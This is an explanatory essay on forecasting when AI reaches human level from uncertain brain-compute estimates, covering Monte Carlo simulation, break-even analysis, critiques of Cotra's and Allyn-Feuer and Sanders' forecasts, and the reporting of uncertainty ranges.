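Using their own estimates of the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. To rely less on their own judgement, they also have a computer combine different values that other scientists have published for each factor, which lowers the chance to 30%.

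Carlsmith's central figure can mislead in the same way. If it is treated as exact, Fugaku is certainly fast enough, but with a spread of two orders of magnitude the chance drops to 90%.

The Fermi result depends heavily on the rate at which life begins, which Sandberg and colleagues give a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, this input alone leaves a 41% chance that the expected number is below one. They defend the width with arguments from chemistry, and a reader who rejects those arguments can reject the conclusion. A forecaster who gives the brain estimate a very wide range should defend that range too, since its width will determine much of the answer.

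### A forecast below 1%

Multiplication can also make AI look too unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones happen:

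| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
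| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Few of the individual figures look extreme. Ten steps averaging 58% give a combined probability of 0.4%, and even 80% per step would give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend theirs by arguing that the steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that each figure assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they expect much faster factory building in a world on its way to AGI than they expect overall.

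Christiano objected to treating most of these steps as separate requirements. A war, a slow training method or a shortage of chips makes AGI harder to build, but good progress elsewhere can make up for it. He thinks forecasters should add up such factors, estimate the quantities, and then ask how likely their product is to be large enough.

His example uses five independent quantities that are each as likely to be above average as below. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. Careful conditional probabilities don't fix this, because they correctly give the chance that all five succeed, while the project only needs the total to be high enough. With running costs, for example, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an hour of work, so a large success at the first step could make up for disappointing chips at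 the third.

Christiano also suspected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count some evidence more than once. They cite the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that the necessary algorithms will be developed and that AI will learn fast enough. But by their own estimate of the brain's compute, he argued, the computers in those cars are far too weak for the job. If the hardware alone explains the slow progress, that progress is weak evidence about algorithms or learning.

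Another commenter pointed out that the list has five ways events could derail AGI and none that could speed it up. An arms race between governments, a flood of investment, or an expensive AGI that makes key discoveries could each speed it up. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on course to AGI raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. The paper's side replied that adding such scenarios is very reasonable and does lead to much higher numbers. The headline figure therefore depends on leaving them out.

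The brain estimate is another weakness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise Carlsmith's range as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which leaves out the lower half of his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Their own estimate is 10²⁰ to 10²¹, with an 80% range of about four orders of magnitude either way, which excludes Carlsmith's central figure. Experience since 2023 also counts against such a high estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro writes at a conversational pace with about 2×10¹² FLOP/s, about eight orders of magnitude less than their estimate, and does a good deal of skilled work at a computer. It still falls short of doing nearly all valuable work, though, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders always expected impressive but uneven AI to arrive first.

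The forecast would stay low even if the brain estimate were corrected. The estimate mainly affects the 16% step, and if that step were certain, the product would still be only 2.5%. The forecast is low mostly because it treats so many factors as requirements.

Some requirements are real, however. If the definition of human-level AI includes physical work, someone has to build the robots, and a war that destroyed the leading chip factories could delay progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate only a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments they consider. Even if that is too pessimistic, a forecast based purely on compute growth leaves such events out.

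A forecaster should combine the graphics card's speed and the software's efficiency in one calculation, because a program that needs a tenth of the operations is as good as a card that is ten times faster. The forecaster should then multiply the result by the chance that somebody writes and trains the program.

### Running the combination

For a few independent lognormal figures, the square-root rule is enough. A date is harder, because the formula divides the gap by a growth rate and because some of the possible gaps have already closed. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the inputs thousands of times. A spreadsheet can do it:

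1. Write down the formula, which here is the gap divided by the yearly gain, both in orders of magnitude.
2. Give each input a distribution. Use a lognormal curve if there is a best guess and a spread. If only the ends of the range are clear, make every order of magnitude between them equally likely, as Sandberg and colleagues did for most of their factors.
3. Draw one random value for each input. If two inputs share a cause, draw the shared error once and apply it to both.
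4. Calculate the wait. If the machine already has enough compute, record a wait of zero.
5. Repeat 10,000 times, which is enough to pin down a 25% chance to within about one percentage point.
6. Sort the results and read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with one input fixed at its median, to find out how much of the range that input causes.

These inputs for the graphics card are rough, but they are in line with the figures in earlier sections:

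| Input | Middle value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | spread of two orders of magnitude |
| Share of peak speed that the software reaches | half | spread of a tenth of an order of magnitude |
| Yearly gain in speed at the same price | about 47% | anything from 35 to 60% |

In about 24% of the runs the wait is zero, because the card was already fast enough when it came out in 2022. The median wait is about eight years (2030) and the 90th percentile is about 24 years (2046). Fixing the growth rate barely changes these results, but fixing the compute requirement narrows the middle 80% of waits to between seven and ten years, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the brain's compute. Setting all three inputs at their unfavourable tenth percentile gives a wait of almost 30 years, which is roughly the 95th percentile of the simulated waits.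 This overshoots the 90th percentile only a little because one input is so much more uncertain than the others.

The shapes of the curves are partly guesswork. *When input distributions are unknown*, by the risk analyst Scott Ferson and colleagues, points out that analysts often lack the data to choose a distribution and have to assume one, so it is worth rerunning the simulation with a different shape. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and cannot fall outside that range, the chance that the card was already fast enough drops from 24% to 15%. No wait can then exceed 26 years, whereas about one run in twelve does under the lognormal curve. Carlsmith's own odds, which allow for requirements below 10¹³ and above 10¹⁷, agree better with the lognormal version.

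## Testing a conclusion that holds only at the favourable end

In about a quarter of the simulation's runs, those with a low compute requirement, the graphics card was fast enough from the day NVIDIA released it. The claim that the card is fast enough therefore holds only at the favourable end of the range. It may still be true, because the real requirement could well be low. But published estimates for the brain run from about 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and anyone who can choose freely among them can make almost any machine look human-level.

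Five checks help to tell a reasonable choice from a convenient one:

1. Find the break-even value, the value of the uncertain input at which the conclusion stops holding.
2. Find how much probability lies on the favourable side of it.
3. Ask whether the reason for choosing that end is independent of the conclusion. A good reason would still apply if it led somewhere unwelcome.
4. See whether the forecaster made the same choice for every other input.
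5. See whether events have already ruled that end out.

A forecast from 2019 makes a good test case, because enough time has passed to compare it with what happened.

### A forecast from March 2019

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth. He estimated that the largest run, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. A company able to spend $20 billion on one run could keep up with the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a government spending 1% of US output could do so for five or six.

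Carey also worked out which milestones the trend would pass, including the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years, long enough to produce an adult, and for 300 years, about as long as a person would need to play the 2.5 million games of Go after which AlphaGo Zero became superhuman. Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3×10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far out of reach.

The first two milestones depend on the brain estimate. Carey used a list from AI Impacts with a median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In March 2019 a forum post objected that the higher figures on that list are for simulating a physical brain in great detail, when the question is how much useful computation a brain does. The writer preferred Moravec's 10¹³ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, which come from comparing parts of the brain with programs that do similar work, and used 10¹⁶ for the arithmetic:

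- 18 years is 5.7×10⁸ seconds, so the first milestone is 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP, which the writer rounded to 10²⁵.
- 300 years is 9.5×10⁹ seconds, so the second is 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

AlphaGo Zero used about 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. If the trend held, training runs would pass the 18-year milestone in under a year and the 300-year one about a year later. Even if growth slowed, the writer expected an 18-year run within five years, by March 2024. After that, reaching human-level AI would depend on better algorithms.

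### How wrong could the brain figure be?

The writer thought the trend could last about 2.5 more years, until September 2021. That is almost four years after AlphaGo Zero, and four years of tenfold growth turns 10²³ FLOP into 10²⁷. Dividing by the number of seconds gives the largest brain figure that would still let a run reach each milestone:

| Milestone | Calculation | Break-even requirement | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
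|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 10²⁷ ÷ 5.7×10⁸ | 1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 180 times higher |
| 300 years | 10²⁷ ÷ 9.5×10⁹ | 1.1×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 11 times higher |

In round numbers, the break-even values are 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁷. On the writer's own trend, the 18-year forecast didn't need the low figures, because it would just have held at the median of Carey's list, and he had himself expected runs to pass that version of the milestone within 3.5 years. The writer also gave roughly this margin for error in a footnote, warning that the hardware could be many decades away if the brain needed more than a couple of extra orders of magnitude.

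How much probability lies below these values depends on whose range we use. On the 2019 list, 1.8×10¹⁸ is slightly above the median and 1.1×10¹⁷ is below it, so the 300-year forecast looked like a conclusion that held only at the favourable end. But a list of published estimates is a poor probability distribution, because a simulation of every cell's chemistry gets the same weight as a simple count of signals. Carlsmith's odds, published a year later, put 75% of the probability below 10¹⁷. If we spread the probability in his next band evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 81% of the total lies below 1.8×10¹⁸. By his odds, both forecasts hold across most of the range.

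However, a break-even value takes every other input as given, and the most doubtful input here was the growth trend. We can run the same check on growth by fixing the brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The largest run then had to grow 57-fold from AlphaGo Zero's 10²³ FLOP to reach 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP, which takes only 1.9-fold growth a year over the 6.4 years to March 2024. Passing the 300-year milestone by March 2021 required 950-fold growth in 3.4 years, or 7.4-fold a year. The five-year forecast could therefore hold even if growth slowed drastically, while the two-year forecast needed most of the trend to continue.

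### Was the low figure a fair choice?

The writer's reason for preferring low figures seems independent of the conclusion. Someone who wanted human-level AI to be far away would still have to admit that a detailed simulation of a calculator takes more computing than the calculator itself does. Carey, who used the higher figures, also conceded that the computing needed to simulate a brain might overstate the brain's useful computation by one or more orders of magnitude.

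The reason justifies leaving out simulations of cell chemistry, but it doesn't justify choosing any particular one of the remaining estimates. Kurzweil's sources include an estimate of 10¹⁷, from comparing human hearing with teleconferencing software, and one of 10¹⁵, from software that copied a small part of the cerebellum. With Moravec's 10¹³, the estimates span four orders of magnitude, and the writer's 10¹⁶ is in the upper half of that range. A writer looking for the most helpful number would have chosen Moravec's.

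The other inputs were less balanced. The writer lacked data on training runs since OpenAI's analysis and assumed that they had stayed on the trend, while admitting that they might already have left it. The claim about compute relies on this optimistic assumption, and the claim about human-level AI needs several more. Somebody has to invent software that learns about as efficiently as a child, or at worst as inefficiently as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

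A later commenter also thought that the two milestones measured the wrong thing. Researchers try out many designs before the final training run, and this search is more like the evolution of the human brain than like a childhood. On this view, only the evolutionary milestone is a safe upper limit on the compute needed, and the actual amount depends on how much human insight can shorten the search. Carey expected designers to supply most of the algorithm with almost no computation, but neither Carey nor the commenter had a way to measure how much human insight would help.

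AlphaGo Zero had already given some reason to doubt Moravec's figure. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, 18 years of brain activity comes to 5.7×10²¹ FLOP and 300 years to 9.5×10²² FLOP. By 2017, AlphaGo Zero's training had used more compute than either, yet the system could only play Go.

### What the training runs did

The trend broke almost immediately. Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, names AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP, no more than AlphaGo Zero two years earlier. GPT-3 used 3.1×10²³ FLOP in 2020, when staying on the trend would have required about 150 times as much.

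| Forecast, with the brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Compute needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18-year run by early 2020, if the trend held | 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP | Missed; GPT-4 passed it in 2023 |
| 300-year run by early 2021, if the trend held | 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP | Missed; Grok-3 passed it in February 2025 |
| 18-year run by March 2024, even with a slowdown | 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP | Met, about a year early |

Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and training time that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train. That estimate is imprecise, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, because the developer of Inflection-2, another 2023 model, published a figure of 10²⁵. xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6×10²⁶ and was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is well above the 1.9-fold annual growth required for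 the five-year forecast, but below the 7.4-fold required for the two-year one.

The real runs also lower the break-even value for the brain. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, was the largest run on Epoch AI's list from before March 2024. Dividing that by 18 years gives a break-even value of about 9×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some twenty times lower than the writer's trend implied. With Carey's median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same five-year forecast would have required a run of 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP. Even Grok 4, released in 2025, fell slightly short of that at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

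So the choice of a low figure decided whether the 18-year forecast came true, even though it made no difference to the forecast on the writer's own assumptions. A break-even value is only as reliable as the other inputs used to calculate it, and it's worth recalculating with a pessimistic value for each of them.

The forecast about compute was good, but it was a weaker guide to ability. If the brain runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used as much compute as about 67 years of brain activity, and Grok-3's as much as about 1,460 years, yet neither model could do everything an 18-year-old can. The writer had allowed for this by expecting a wait for algorithms, but the same facts fit equally well with 10¹⁶ being too low an estimate.

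### When a threshold passes and nothing happens

This ambiguity had come up before the 2019 post. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that OpenAI's analysis weakened the case for expecting human-level AI soon. If recent progress had taken far more compute than people realised, each unit of compute was producing less progress than they had thought. The post's writer expressed this as an equation: capability = compute × quality of algorithms. If compute is higher than expected and capability looks the same, the estimate for algorithms has to fall. The writer accepted this as the default, but thought people judged capability so roughly that part of the correction could be a higher estimate of capability instead.

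Cotra drew a different conclusion from a similar observation. Her lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32, and allows for machine learning being about a thousand times less efficient. The resulting distribution was wide enough to include training runs that companies had already done. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million. She argued that if a transformative model could have been trained for $30 million or even $1 billion, some company would have trained one.

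Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and left probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged. In between, the discount shrank evenly with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10²⁵ kept half its probability. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon neural network's, and less than 5% of the others'. She describes this as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, although losing 30% is a factor of only 1.4. She also had other objections to that anchor, including that current models need far more examples than people do.

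One critic called this reasoning fallacious, arguing that if a small amount of compute is enough with the right algorithm, and larger runs have failed, then current algorithms must be very poor and have much room to improve. The critic admitted that poor algorithms might keep holding the field back, but expected companies to overcome this by spending heavily on compute until they had an AI good enough to help with the research. Someone replied that Cotra had adjusted her estimate of the compute needed for training with current algorithms, not her estimate of the brain's own compute.

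Byrnes made the critics' case more carefully in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks and that nobody yet understands. Companies couldn't use it yet even if it needed little compute, so their failure to do so isn't evidence of how much it needs. His later *Foom & Doom 1* also addresses the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm.

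Much of this disagreement arises because Cotra and Byrnes ask different questions. Cotra's distribution describes the compute that training would take with the algorithms of 2020, so poor algorithms raise the requirement. Byrnes asks how much compute is needed once somebody has found the right algorithm, and he acknowledges that Cotra explicitly set his assumptions aside. One person could consistently believe that the right algorithm needs 10²⁴ FLOP and that the algorithms of 2020 needed 10³². The remaining dispute is whether the requirement falls steadily, as Cotra assumed, or drops suddenly after a discovery.

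#### The same evidence for both sides

A small calculation shows how far a passed threshold should move us. Suppose the requirement is either low, so that past runs were big enough given good software, or high, so that they weren't. Suppose also that existing software either is or isn't good enough to take advantage of a low requirement. Before looking at the evidence, give each of these an even chance, independently of the other:

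| | Software good enough | Software not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Low requirement | 25%, and human-level AI exists | 25%, and it doesn't |
| High requirement | 25%, and it doesn't | 25%, and it doesn't |

We then find no human-level AI. That rules out only the top left cell, so the other three now have a third of the probability each. This one observation lowers the chance of a low requirement from 50% to 33%, as Cotra would expect, and raises the chance that software isn't good enough from 50% to 67%, as her critics would expect.

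The size of each change depends on how good we thought the software was. If *q* is the chance we gave to its being good enough, and a low requirement started at 50%, the chance of a low requirement afterwards is (1 − *q*) ÷ (2 − *q*):

| Chance beforehand that software was good enough | Low requirement, after starting at 50% | Software not good enough, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 90%, then 95% |
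| 50% | 33% | 50%, then 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 10%, then 18% |

Someone who thought the software was hopeless learns almost nothing when the threshold is passed, while someone who thought it was nearly ready should largely give up on the low requirement. Cotra was considering methods that companies already had and could easily pay for, so the bottom row is closer to her case. Byrnes was considering an algorithm that nobody had discovered, so his case is near the top.

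He can't blame the software for ever, though. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the low-compute algorithm, if one exists. After ten years without success, *q* has risen to 65% and the chance of a low requirement has fallen from 50% to 26%. Anyone who defends a low figure by blaming the software should say how long a search would have to fail before they changed their mind.

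We can also repeat Cotra's adjustment with later data. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and benefited from about five years of better algorithms. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI measures, its training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 didn't transform the world economy, and Cotra had centred the lifetime anchor at only about 10²⁷ before her adjustment. By the reasoning she used to remove 30% of that anchor in 2020, we should now remove well over half. The exact share is uncertain because this applies an average rate of algorithmic progress to a task nobody has yet achieved. The same data partly support the critics, since algorithms turned out to have much more room for improvement than she assumed.

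#### Testing the estimate on smaller brains

Forecasters can test a brain figure before human-level AI exists, because the same method gives a figure for every animal. The 2019 writer scaled 10¹⁶ FLOP/s down in proportion to the number of neurons in the cortex and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, at about the level of a blackbird. The writer found this encouraging because it left plenty of room for more impressive systems as compute approached the human level.

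A commenter found blackbirds vastly more impressive than AlphaZero, because a bird copes with the physical world, where it has countless possible actions and often only one chance to learn which are fatal. The commenter took the gap as a sign that the algorithms needed a lot of work. The writer replied that training a network is more like evolution than like a bird's own learning, and that a program could be superhuman at one game while a bird is mediocre at many things.

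Yudkowsky makes a similar point against Moravec's figure, arguing that if having the brain's compute were nearly enough, supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. Cotra ran the same test on her own framework, which implied that 2020 models should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She saw no obvious conflict with what those models could do.

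Comparisons with animals have the same ambiguity as the comparison with humans, since a program that does worse than a bird may have too little compute or poor software. They are still useful because there are so many of them. If a brain estimate puts current machines level in compute with an animal whose abilities they plainly can't match, the mismatch needs an explanation, and the explanation should work for every such animal. The comparisons are also hard to score, because there is no agreed way to decide whether a language model is more capable than a mouse.

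### Forecasts, conditions and risks

The standard of proof for a conclusion that holds only at the favourable end depends on how it is used. The 2019 writer used low brain figures to forecast an 18-year run within five years, to say what would follow if the trend continued, and to warn safety researchers that the last breakthroughs would probably be in software, where they are harder to monitor and foresee.

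A headline forecast should be more likely true than not. For the graphics card, the break-even requirement is 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's odds give about a 29% chance that the actual requirement is lower than that, which would make the card fast enough if software reaches its full peak speed. "This card is fast enough to run a human-level system" is therefore a bad headline for anyone who accepts his odds.

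Byrnes doesn't accept Carlsmith's odds. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming card of January 2023 would be enough for human-level AI after a few years of work on efficiency, so he doesn't think the conclusion depends on the favourable end of the range. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because Carlsmith's is for brain-like software, while Byrnes allows any kind. Someone who quotes the 75% should be ready to defend the assumption that human-level software can work quite differently from a brain.

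A conditional needs no probability to be true. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, the card has eight times what it needs, and this holds even for a reader who thinks 10¹³ is absurd. Byrnes's discussion of the lifetime anchor is a good model. He lists his assumptions at the start and warns that he doesn't exactly believe them. He then works out what would follow if somebody discovered the brain's learning algorithm:

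- Turning rough research code into large-scale training software might take three to six years. The comparable step for neural networks took about seven, from an influential image recogniser in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019.
- A full training run might cost less than $10 million.
- Training might add less than five years, if engineers can run it much faster than a human childhood.

Byrnes calls the cost and the training time plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25%, and says the same of the whole process taking under ten years. Quoting "under ten years" without his assumptions turns this into an unconditional forecast that he never made. The conditional claim is useful partly as a guide to what to watch for. If he is right, the warning sign will be a new kind of algorithm, which could come from a group with little compute.

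Preparing for a risk that arises only at the favourable end can be worthwhile if that end is likely enough to justify the cost. Suppose a government could spend $1 million now on planning how to govern human-level AI that runs on home computers, and that this would avoid $100 million of harm if such AI arrived. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 1%. If the card has a 24% chance of being fast enough at half its peak speed, and the software has a 10% chance of arriving within the government's planning period, the combined chance is 2.4%. The government should therefore spend the money, even though the scenario probably won't happen.

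The dollar figures and the 10% are invented, and in real cases such numbers are usually the hardest to estimate. But the calculation shows why someone can sensibly reject a claim as a forecast and still act on it. If the software had only a 2% chance of arriving, though, the combined chance would be about 0.5%, and the money for preparation would be better spent elsewhere.

### Two bad uses of uncertainty

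Some people see a range of ten orders of magnitude and decide they can ignore the subject. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes people arguing from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". He thinks people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, until AI advanced faster than most of them expected. He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that a catastrophe from AI is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

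Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and rejects each one he finds, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth:

- *Disasters of this kind are rare.* Nobody has a record of alien visits to consult, and people can choose the comparison that suits them. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.
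- *Disaster is only one of a hundred possibilities.* Listing more harmless reasons for the visit doesn't make the ship any safer, because the items on the list aren't equally likely.
- *Nobody has proved that the danger is real.* Nobody has proved that it isn't, either, so we still need a best guess.

Not knowing how much compute a brain needs leaves low requirements open as well as high ones, so concluding from it that human-level AI must be a long way off is an example of the fallacy. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander makes the same complaint about people who treated the flaws in Cotra's model as a reason to stop worrying. Correcting a serious flaw in the model moved its forecast date closer.

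His own rule for total ignorance is to give a statement a 50% chance. That works for a statement in made-up words, but it fails for dates. Someone who gave 50% to human-level AI before 2040 and 50% to human-level AI before 2060 would be giving it no chance of arriving in the twenty years between. The rule's results depend on how we phrase the question, much as the hundred possibilities for the starship depended on how we divided them up. Even a very uncertain forecaster needs some reasons for how they spread probability across the dates.

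The opposite mistake is to keep taking a possibility seriously just because nobody can disprove it. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, a character called Humbali answers every argument by asking what happens if it's wrong. For example, he asks what happens if a machine can be intelligent only by simulating every neurotransmitter in the brain. Yudkowsky could rebut this, but he expects more what-ifs to follow. He asks people to distinguish the possible from the probable, to look for a theory that makes narrower predictions and, if they can't find one, to put a probability distribution on their ignorance. He also asks them to accept that somebody who knows more may reasonably be more confident.

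Yudkowsky accepts that slow chemical changes inside neurons might turn out to do more of the brain's computing than Moravec allowed, since science does produce surprises of that kind. But he thinks it would be bizarre to discover that the brain is already about as efficient as any intelligent machine could be.

This advice relies on a trained sense of which surprises are likely, but experts' senses differ. Christiano expects the brain to be close to the best possible at some tasks, which is a limited version of the idea that Yudkowsky finds bizarre. An outsider can ask each of them for a probability and for some evidence that would change it, but can't settle the disagreement by judging which of them sounds more confident.

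Carlsmith gives some probability to the brain doing much less useful computation than its signals suggest, and some to its relying on detail inside its cells, without letting either possibility dominate. A reader who finds Yudkowsky persuasive might double Carlsmith's 15% for requirements below 10¹³ FLOP/s and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. The card's chance of being fast enough would then rise from 29% to 41%.

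## Reporting the range and the date

The simulation produced 10,000 possible waiting times for the graphics card, and anyone reporting the result has to choose a few of them. That choice can change the message as much as a tenfold error in the inputs.

### Five ways to state one belief

The simulation used a compute requirement with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a spread of two orders of magnitude. A forecaster who holds that belief could report it in any of these forms:

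| Form | Example | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Whether it may be off by a factor of two or a thousand |
| "Within an order of magnitude" | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | How likely the truth is to lie inside (here, 38%) |
| Interval with its probability | 80% chance of 2.7×10¹² to 3.7×10¹⁷ | Where in the interval most of the probability lies |
| Chances of exceeding given values | 69% above 10¹⁴, 31% above 10¹⁶, 7% above 10¹⁸ | How far the requirement might lie beyond the last value |
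| Full distribution | A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred at 15 | Which parts come from evidence and which from the choice of curve |

A reader who sees only 10¹⁵ will conclude that the card is too slow, even though the full estimate implies almost a 30% chance that the card is fast enough at its peak speed.

Estimates described as "within an order of magnitude" usually come without a probability. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) expresses the world's computing capacity as a number of human brains, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Sharma puts the published range at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and tells readers to treat the brain counts as good to within a factor of ten. Carlsmith's probabilities for brain-like software put only 30% between those two values. Sharma writes "at minimum" beside the ±1 order of magnitude and calls the brain a rough yardstick, but a reader in a hurry will take the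 factor of ten as a guarantee.

An early guidance note from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) set a stricter rule, letting authors state an order of magnitude only if it stayed the same under any reasonable assumptions. Estimates of the brain's compute fail that test, since Byrnes's and Carlsmith's differ tenfold.

A forecaster who reports an interval should also state its probability, because the same belief can look confident or hopelessly uncertain depending on the interval chosen. For the belief in the table, a 50% interval covers 2.7 orders of magnitude, an 80% interval covers 5.1 and a 95% interval covers 7.8.

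Probabilities that the requirement exceeds given values are the most useful form for someone with a particular machine in mind, who can look up its speed and read off the odds. All the other forms can be derived from a full distribution, but it also gives more detail than the forecaster knows. For example, the curve here puts about 0.1% on requirements above 10²¹, while Carlsmith said only "under 10%".

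### Matching the form to the evidence

Climate scientists had to solve this problem for hundreds of authors at once. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out six levels of knowledge about a quantity and a suitable kind of statement for each:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or hard to measure or understand | How much evidence there is and how well it agrees, in words |
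| Its direction only | The direction, and why they don't expect the opposite |
| Its order of magnitude | The figure, their confidence in it, and any assumption it is sensitive to |
| A range | The range, its probability if possible, and what sets the outer limits |
| The probability of an event or a range | The probability, and the chances of other outcomes |
| A whole distribution | A graph or percentiles, with figures for the tails |

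For the last two levels, the authors' confidence should be "high" or "very high". Confidence is a separate scale from probability in this system, and it depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

By this standard, "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" belongs in the top row because it is ambiguous. The compute requirement belongs in the fourth row. Several people have estimated it and can explain their outer limits, but they disagree about the method, and nobody can check the answer yet. The results of the simulation's 10,000 runs also belong in the fourth row, although they appear to fit the bottom one, because running a program on judgements doesn't raise anyone's confidence in them. A forecaster can still publish the whole curve, since other people may want to reuse it, but should label it as one person's beliefs.

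Mastrandrea and colleagues also define some everyday words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The card's 24% chance of being fast enough in practice would be "unlikely", and so would a 12% chance, although the difference would matter to a government deciding whether to prepare. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to these words wherever authors have them. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", and giving every unfamiliar statement a 50% chance makes the same mistake.

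Two more of its rules suit AI forecasts well. When one finding depends on another, authors should assess each separately, so a forecast should give one probability that the card is fast enough and another that somebody writes the software. When a group makes an estimate, each member should write down a figure before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and then trust it too much.

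### Which centre?

"The expected requirement is 10¹⁵" could refer to the median, the mean (the ordinary average) or the mode (the single most likely value). For a bell curve these are the same number. For a lognormal distribution they can be very far apart, and the gap between mean and median grows quickly with the spread *s*:

mean ÷ median = 10^(1.15 × *s*²)

| Spread in orders of magnitude | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
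|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 72% |
| 1 | 14 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 390 | 96% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 99% |

If a forecaster's estimate of the compute requirement is lognormal, with a median of 10¹⁵ and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, its mean is 4×10¹⁹. The forecaster is then 99% sure that the requirement is below the mean.

The mean can also suggest opposite conclusions depending on which way we write the ratio. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the mean requirement is about 170 times the card's peak speed, so the card seems to fall far short. But if we divide the card's peak speed by each possible requirement and average the results, we get about 1.2, so the card seems to have more than it needs. Both calculations are correct, but the first mean depends mostly on a few huge requirements and the second on a few tiny ones. The median puts the card at a twelfth of the requirement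 whichever ratio we use.

Someone who must pay for however much compute turns out to be necessary should budget with the mean, because it takes the rare, enormous bills into account. With a spread this wide, though, the budget would depend almost entirely on the shape of the upper tail, the part of the curve with the least evidence behind it.

The mode is even worse for compute, because it depends on how we divide the scale. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the most likely value is 1/200 of the median if we use equal steps of FLOP/s, but equals the median if we use factors of ten.

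The mode, median and mean of a date forecast can differ, even though everyone counts years in equal steps. In the simulation of the graphics card, the most likely single year for a fast enough card is 2022, because the card was fast enough on release in 24% of the runs and no later year accounts for more than a few per cent. The median is 2030. The mean is about 2032, because some runs have very long waits. A journalist could report any of these as the model's predicted date.

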